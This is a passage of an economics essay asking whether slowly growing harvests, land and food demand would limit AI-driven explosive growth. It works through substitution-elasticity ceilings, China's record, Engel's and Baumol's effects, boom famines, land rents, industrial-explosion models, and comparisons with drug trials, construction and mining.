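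Farm labour could change much faster than land or output, because factories can build robots all year round. If robots did 90% of farm work within ten years while output grew by 13%, output per hour of human work would rise elevenfold, or about 27% a year. In the United States, it grew by nearly 4% a year between 1948 and 2017. Farming's labour productivity could therefore come close to explosive growth while growth in food output barely increased.

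Where that happened would depend on wages. OECD-FAO estimates that a farm worker produces about $21,000 of value a year in a high-income country and just under $1,000 in a low-income one. A robot that costs $5,000 a year to own and run would pay for itself in California but lose money in Malawi unless it also raised the yield. Farms in the places with the largest yield gaps have the least reason to buy robots to save labour, so robots there would have to pay for themselves by raising yields through timely weeding and sowing.

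Food prices would fall more slowly, because labour makes up only 12% of American farm expenses. Higher yields would also cut costs, because a farmer who harvests 30% more from a rented field pays 23% less rent per tonne. If farmers needed 30% less land, rents would also fall, which would hurt landowners but benefit nearly everyone else. Fertiliser and fuel prices would still depend on energy and mining costs, so cheap food would depend partly on cheap energy.

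## Could slow food production hold back growth in the rest of the economy?

Suppose capable AI raises the world's harvest by 5.5% a year while the rest of the economy grows by 30% a year. After ten years, the harvest would be 1.7 times as large and the rest of the economy almost 14 times as large. Whether that gap slows total growth depends on how easily other goods can replace food and how much more food people want as they get richer. Most models of AI and growth treat substitution carefully but leave out how demand for food changes with income.

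### The ceiling that a fixed harvest would set

Jones and Tonetti also apply their formula for unlimited automation to the whole economy. Unlimited software, now about 2% of American GDP, would add 2% or less. Unlimited office work, at a third of GDP, would add about 18%. The same formula can run the other way, with farming as the only part that does not improve. Let F be farm output, E the output of everything else and Y the total:

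Y^(−k) = a × F^(−k) + b × E^(−k), where k = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution between food and other goods, and a and b are fixed weights. When σ is below 1, k is positive, so the term containing E becomes very small when E is very large.

1. Let E grow without limit. Its term falls to zero, which leaves Ymax^(−k) = a × F^(−k).
2. Divide both sides by today's Y^(−k). The result is (Ymax ÷ Y)^(−k) = a × (F ÷ Y)^(−k).
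3. If the price of food equals what the last tonne adds to total output, the right-hand side is farming's share of GDP, s.
4. So Ymax ÷ Y = s^(−1/k), which is the same as s^(σ ÷ (σ − 1)).

Farming, forestry and fishing make up about 4% of world GDP, according to the World Bank. The table uses that share, and its last two columns are based on an assumed growth rate of 30% a year for the rest of the economy.

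| σ | Ceiling if the harvest never grows | Years to reach it at 30% growth | Total output after ten years, harvest fixed | Total output after ten years, harvest ×1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ×1.4 | 1.4 | ×1.4 | ×2.4 |
| 0.3 | ×4.0 | 5.3 | ×3.9 | ×6.3 |
| 0.5 | ×25 | 12.3 | ×9.1 | ×10.8 |
| 1 | None | Never | ×12.4 | ×12.7 |

At a σ of 0.3, an economy that kept growing by 30% a year would reach a ceiling of four times its starting size in a little over five years, but growth would slow well before then. By the fifth year, total growth would have halved to about 15%, and buyers would be spending 47% of their income on farm goods. The ceiling rises in proportion to farm output, so a harvest 1.7 times as large would raise it from 4 to 6.8.

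If σ is 1, there is no ceiling. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) uses that value for physical tasks that machines cannot do. In that model, such tasks slow growth in proportion to their share of output but never stop it. A sector that makes up 4% of output would reduce growth from 30% to about 29%.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which sets out Epoch AI's case in full, uses nearly the same equation as Jones and Tonetti but gets a much higher ceiling on output. With a σ of 0.3 and 4% of tasks left unautomated, output could rise 99-fold instead of fourfold. The ceiling is higher because the model lets all the workers and machines freed from automated tasks move to the remaining ones. Each remaining task then gets 25 times the inputs it had, which multiplies the roughly fourfold gain by 25. That is reasonable for a call centre or a building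 site. But a wheat field with 25 times as many workers and tractors would yield only a little more wheat, so Jones and Tonetti's lower ceiling is the right one for farming, at least until factories can make staple food.

### A test on China

Jones and Tonetti based their σ of 0.3 on estimates of how easily machines replace workers across an industry. They treat those estimates as an upper limit. One review of that literature reports an average of 0.3, while recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 and consider values below about a third implausibly low, so much of the disagreement between the two papers is over a difference of a few tenths in σ.

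None of these numbers is about food. When a good takes a small share of spending, σ is close to its price elasticity, the percentage by which buyers cut back when its price rises by 1%. Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated in 2013 that this elasticity is only about 0.05 for the main staple crops. A 2010 review by Tatiana Andreyeva and colleagues found 0.27 to 0.81 for groups of foods in American shops, where a buyer can switch from beef to chicken. Food as a whole should lie between the staple-crop and shop estimates, so 0.3 may be too high, and at 0.1 the table shows that very little growth is possible.

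China's growth from 1978 to 2010 is a rough test of this limit. Its national accounts show that GDP rose about twentyfold while farm output rose about fourfold. Farming was 28% of GDP at the start, so with a σ of 0.3, GDP could have grown by at most 0.28^(−0.43), or 1.7, times the fourfold rise in farm output, which is about sevenfold. With a σ of 0.5, the ceiling would have been about fourteenfold. China exceeded both, and farming's share of GDP fell to about 10%, although the formula implies it should have risen sharply. The country imported some food, chiefly soybeans, but grew most of what it ate.

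The formula fails because it assumes that a household with twice the income wants twice as much of everything, including food, at unchanged prices. Ernst Engel showed in 1857, using the budgets of Belgian families, that poorer families spend a larger share of their budgets on food, a pattern now known as Engel's law. Americans spend about 11% of their disposable income on food, including restaurant meals, while families in some of the poorest countries spend more than half.

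Fast productivity growth also shrank farming's share of the economy. William Baumol argued in 1967 that industries whose productivity grows slowly become relatively expensive and take up more of people's spending, while those that improve quickly become cheaper and take up less. American farm productivity grew quickly after 1950, and farming's share of GDP fell from about 7% to under 1%. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes Charles Jones's conclusion that growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

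If growth in the rest of the economy took off, farming would go from being a relatively fast-improving sector to a slow one. By Baumol's argument, that would push farming's share of GDP up, even as Engel's law continued to lower it.

### Which force would win

Recent forecasts give a rough idea of how demand for farm goods responds to income. OECD-FAO expects farm production to grow by about 1.3% a year. Population grows by about 0.8%, so production per person grows by about 0.5%, while income grows by about 1.6%. That works out to roughly 0.3% more demand for each extra 1% of income.

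If total output grows nearly fourteenfold in a decade and population grows by 8%, income per person rises about 12.8 times. With an income elasticity of 0.3, demand for farm goods then rises 2.3 times (12.8^0.3 × 1.08). Counting calories gives a similar answer. Americans each have about 1,000 kilocalories of animal products available per day. If all the feed came from crops and animals converted it at 12% efficiency, an American diet would take about 11,000 kilocalories of crops a day, nearly three times what the world grows per person. The true multiple is lower because cattle get part of their food from grass.

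If farmers produce less than people want, prices rise until buyers cut back. The next table assumes that a 1% price rise cuts demand by 0.3%. It covers harvest growth from zero to the fastest rate that capable AI seems likely to bring.

| Harvest after ten years | Farm prices relative to other goods | Farming's share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | ×16 | 4.8% |
| ×1.23 | ×8 | 3.0% |
| ×1.71 | ×2.8 | 1.4% |
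| ×2.47 | ×0.8 | 0.6% |

Total growth is the average of each sector's growth, weighted by its share of GDP. Farming's share never passes 5% in the table, so even a harvest that did not grow would lower the economy's 30% growth by less than 1.5 percentage points. The middle harvest would lower it by about half a point.

The price elasticity is the weakest number in this estimate. At 0.1 instead of 0.3, prices in the middle case rise about 21-fold and farming reaches 10% of GDP, which would take a couple of percentage points off growth. At the 0.05 that Roberts and Schlenker found, prices would reach several hundred times today's and farming would take more than all of GDP, which is impossible. Their estimate describes how buyers respond within a year or so, but over ten years people would eat less beef and farmers would plant more. Factory-made protein also loosely caps feed prices, since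 many companies would build factories like the one Solar Foods plans if soybean meal cost ten times as much as it does now.

Retail food prices would rise less than farm prices. American farmers receive about 16 cents of each dollar Americans spend on food, so an eightfold rise in farm prices would roughly double the grocery bill if processing and transport prices kept pace with those of other goods.

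### People who would go hungry in a boom

The averages are based on the assumption that everyone's income rises. A family in Malawi that spends more than half its income on food, much of it plain maize, gets no protection from high prices if its own income doesn't rise with the boom. In a richer world, other people would bid for the same maize to feed cattle.

Rising incomes for some people have priced others out of food before, on a smaller scale. Amartya Sen called the Bengal famine of 1943 a boom famine, because wartime spending raised incomes in Calcutta and the price of rice rose much faster than rural labourers' earnings. Between two and three million people died, although Sen estimated that the food supply was not exceptionally low. A disaster of this kind would hardly affect GDP, because the victims earn so little. Slow food production therefore looks more dangerous to poor people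 than to economic growth.

The size of the farm sector is also a poor guide to what would happen if harvests fell. With a σ of 0.3, the formula predicts that losing half of all farm production would reduce world output by only 6%. With a σ of 0.1, the loss is 29%, which is still too small for an event that would starve hundreds of millions of people. Farming is 4% of GDP because food is plentiful and therefore cheap. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, since damage to one link can do great harm. For example, a sudden food shortage would wreck a rich economy, even though extra food would add little to it.

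### Who owns the land

High food prices would mostly enrich landowners. In the middle case, the value of farm output rises from 4% of today's GDP to about 19%. Farmland rents are now perhaps a quarter of what farms add to the economy, or 1% of GDP. If cheap robots kept the other costs of growing a tonne of grain at today's level, rents would rise about fourteenfold, to nearly 14% of today's GDP, growing as fast as the whole economy. If demand grew only at its usual pace, rents would fall.

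Rent transfers money from buyers to landowners, so by itself it doesn't reduce output. It does reward anyone who can grow food on less land, and it makes farmers compete with other land users. If electricity use grew in proportion, an economy fourteen times larger would need about 50 terawatts. Solar panels to supply it would cover around 440 million hectares, an area equal to more than a quarter of the world's cropland. Builders could put most of the panels in deserts, but where they used farmland, growth in the rest of the economy would hold back farming.

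### What growth models assume about slow inputs

Jones and Tonetti build the feedback between automation and research into their simulations of the future and measure its strength with a number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a rate of Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes.

In a simulation that continues the history of American private business, Φ is 0.95. With population growing by 1% a year, growth would eventually reach 0.95 × 1% ÷ 0.05, or 19%. But it rises extremely slowly, reaching only 2.5% in 2075, and in 2060 people are just 13% richer than on the old trend. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those of the computer industry. Φ is then about 2, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. Slides Jones presented in May 2026 show a faster version, which reaches 13%.

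Both simulations also have variants in which people must always do 3% of the tasks. In these variants, growth rises for decades, then falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their tasks. In the slow simulation, this variant is indistinguishable from the others for 75 years.

These simulations do not include farming as a separate sector or account for the seasons. Their weak links are jobs that people still do. One could add crop growth as a task that machines cannot speed up and that improves by perhaps 2–5% a year. Total growth would then end up at 2–5%, but only if demand for food rose in step with income, which the Chinese record rules out.

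Critics of the simulations focus on labour. Coey points out that each new idea in the model improves every task by a fixed rule, whereas real inventors would target the bottlenecks, where they could earn the most. The model also has no digital workers whose number could grow with investment. The Bayesian Investor blog goes further, arguing that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. It expects robots that match a typical worker around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% by 2040.

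That is right about jobs, because once a robot can do a task, a company can buy more robots and the task no longer limits production. But σ still matters for whatever stays scarce, and according to the same blog, energy will probably be one such limit. Coey's point about incentives applies to food too, with a delay. If grain prices tripled, much more money would go into plant breeding, but the first resulting varieties would reach farmers about five years later, even if breeders and regulators moved as fast as seems feasible.

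Erdil and Besiroglu treat land as a physical input that investment cannot expand. In their model, growth accelerates as long as a 1% increase in all the inputs that investment can expand, including AI workers, raises output by more than 0.68%, because new ideas make up the difference. Land and other fixed inputs would have to account for nearly a third of output to block the acceleration, but farmland earns about 1% of world income.

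They also argue from history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the first farmers, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped rising with output. From that record alone, they estimate a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower that estimate because land, energy and capital each seem to have room to grow, and conclude that such limits are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Farming's small and probably shrinking share of a fast-growing economy is a better reason to agree with them than the room left for cities.

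### An economy that builds machines while people eat as before

Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* uses American input-output tables, which record how much each of 71 industries buys from the others, such as steel, power and machinery. Binder assumes that robots and AI replace all workers, that no other technology changes and that households keep consuming exactly what they consume now. Binder then calculates the fastest way to turn the remaining output into more productive capacity.

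Growth starts slowly because American industry makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to expand quickly. Machinery and metal output double within months, but electricity, the slowest critical industry, takes 4.3 years to double, or 2.4 if every plant runs around the clock. Once the economy has the right mix of industries, it doubles in about a year, or a little longer with normal working hours. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* shortens the doubling time to four to eight months by letting producers choose cheaper methods.

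In Binder's scenario, food does not limit growth because the extra output is power stations, factories and robots, which don't need food. Households would eat exactly what they eat today, and the share of output that goes into investment passes 60% by the second year and nears 90% by the fourth. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, by contrast, every unit of total output includes food.

Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption constant for so long and also tries versions in which it grows. Even if people consumed 80% of GDP, power output would double in under six years with plants running around the clock. In these versions all consumer goods grow in proportion, which is unrealistic for food. Farms can expand as easily as shoe factories, because the model counts equipment and buildings as capital but not farmland, and it has no growing seasons. People who are four times richer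 also buy four times as much food. The model therefore overstates both how easily food production can grow and how much food people would buy, and these errors partly offset each other.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raises a different objection to this kind of growth. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and leave empty buildings. Its example is a pizzeria that keeps getting more efficient until its customers are sick of pizza and want hamburgers. But growth would stop for this reason only if people ran out of things to want altogether. When they have enough of one good, as with food, they buy something else. Binder replies, in part, that countries in an arms race would invest at very high rates whether or not consumers wanted more. More broadly, the think tank doubts that growth could stay at 30% for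 long, but that doubt does not depend on farming.

| Model | What stays slow | How food enters | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past trends continue | Tasks that people still do | Not separately | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers | The same | Not separately | Near 10% by 2040, then an explosion before 2060 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Land, energy, unautomated tasks | Through land, which they think ample | 30% plausible |
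| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* | Power supply and construction | People eat as they do now | Doubling in about a year, after a slower start |

### How Britain escaped its fields

The Industrial Revolution is one large example of an economy outgrowing its land. The economist Anton Korinek told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it moved the economy's base from land to labour, and he expects AI to bring an equally big shift away from labour.

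Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated in 2025 how land became less of a limit on wages in England. Before 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, as one would expect if a fixed area of land had to support everybody and methods never improved. Between 1750 and 1800 the population grew by about 45%, which in medieval England would have cut wages by more than a quarter. Instead, wages held steady and land rents hardly rose, because land had become less important to production.

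Coal is the most likely reason. Before coal was widely used, people burned wood, fed horses on hay and made cloth from flax and wool, so land limited fuel, transport and clothing as well as food. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that by 1850 England and Wales would have needed woodland covering one and a half times their own area to replace the energy they got from coal.

Britain also relied on farmland abroad, and by 1913 it imported about four-fifths of its wheat. The world as a whole can't import food, so the parallel is only partial. But Britain's experience still shows that an economy can grow much faster than its harvests if it stops using land for things other than food. This is also easier for a modern economy because farming starts at 4% of output. In eighteenth-century England it was at least a third, and workers' food was one of the main costs of producing anything.

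### Drug trials, building sites and mines

Some of what makes farming slow also applies elsewhere. Appetite, which keeps slow farming from mattering much to growth, often does not.

Drug trials look most like crop trials. A company needs about ten years to take a drug from its first human trial to approval. Biology accounts for part of that time, since nobody can learn in six months whether a treatment prevents heart attacks over five years. As with crops, a shortcut depends on finding an early sign that predicts the final result. Companies can also run steps at the same time. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete a large trial won authorisation in Britain less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Its makers had overlapped the trial phases and produced doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, much as seed companies can multiply a variety during its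 trials. Infections were also common enough for the trial to produce a result quickly, which would not happen in a trial of a dementia drug.

Demand for health differs greatly from demand for food. The world spends about 10% of GDP on health, and rich countries spend a larger share than poor ones. Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that this makes sense because, for people who already live comfortably, a third car adds little but an extra year of life adds a lot. Slow medical progress could therefore be a weak link in how well off people feel, even if GDP kept growing. The Conversable Economist blog, discussing Jones's work, suggests that better health could matter more than AI's effect on total output.

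Construction matters far more to fast growth than food does, since nearly all new capacity needs a building. It depends little on biology. Concrete takes about 28 days to reach its rated strength, though builders can load it sooner or use mixes that harden faster. Most delays come from permits, late equipment and jobs that must be done in sequence. The fastest large factories now take about six months from groundbreaking to operation, and most take one to two years. Robots that worked all night could shorten that. In Binder's model, an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years before new capital starts operating lengthens the first doubling of power output from 2.4 years to about four.

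Mining, like farming, depends on what nature provides. A copper mine with ore of half the grade has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. New mines take about 16 years on average from discovery to first production, but exploration, finance and permits account for much of this. Unlike food crops, metals have no natural yearly production cycle and can be reused. Buyers can also often replace a scarce metal, as power companies did when they hung aluminium cables instead of copper ones. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

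| Feature of farming | Drug trials | Construction | Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature sets the pace of each step | Often: disease takes time to develop | Rarely | Rarely |
| More money buys parallel work | Yes, more patients and hospitals | Yes | Yes, more mines |
| Tests must sample varied conditions | Yes, varied patients | Somewhat: ground differs by site | Yes, every deposit differs |
| A fixed natural stock limits output | No | Only where land is scarce | Yes, ore gets poorer |
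| Rules and paperwork add years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand levels off as incomes rise | No | No | Less than for food |

The last row matters most for growth. If machines did most of the work, each extra machine would require more metal, buildings and electricity, but the number of people to feed would stay about the same.
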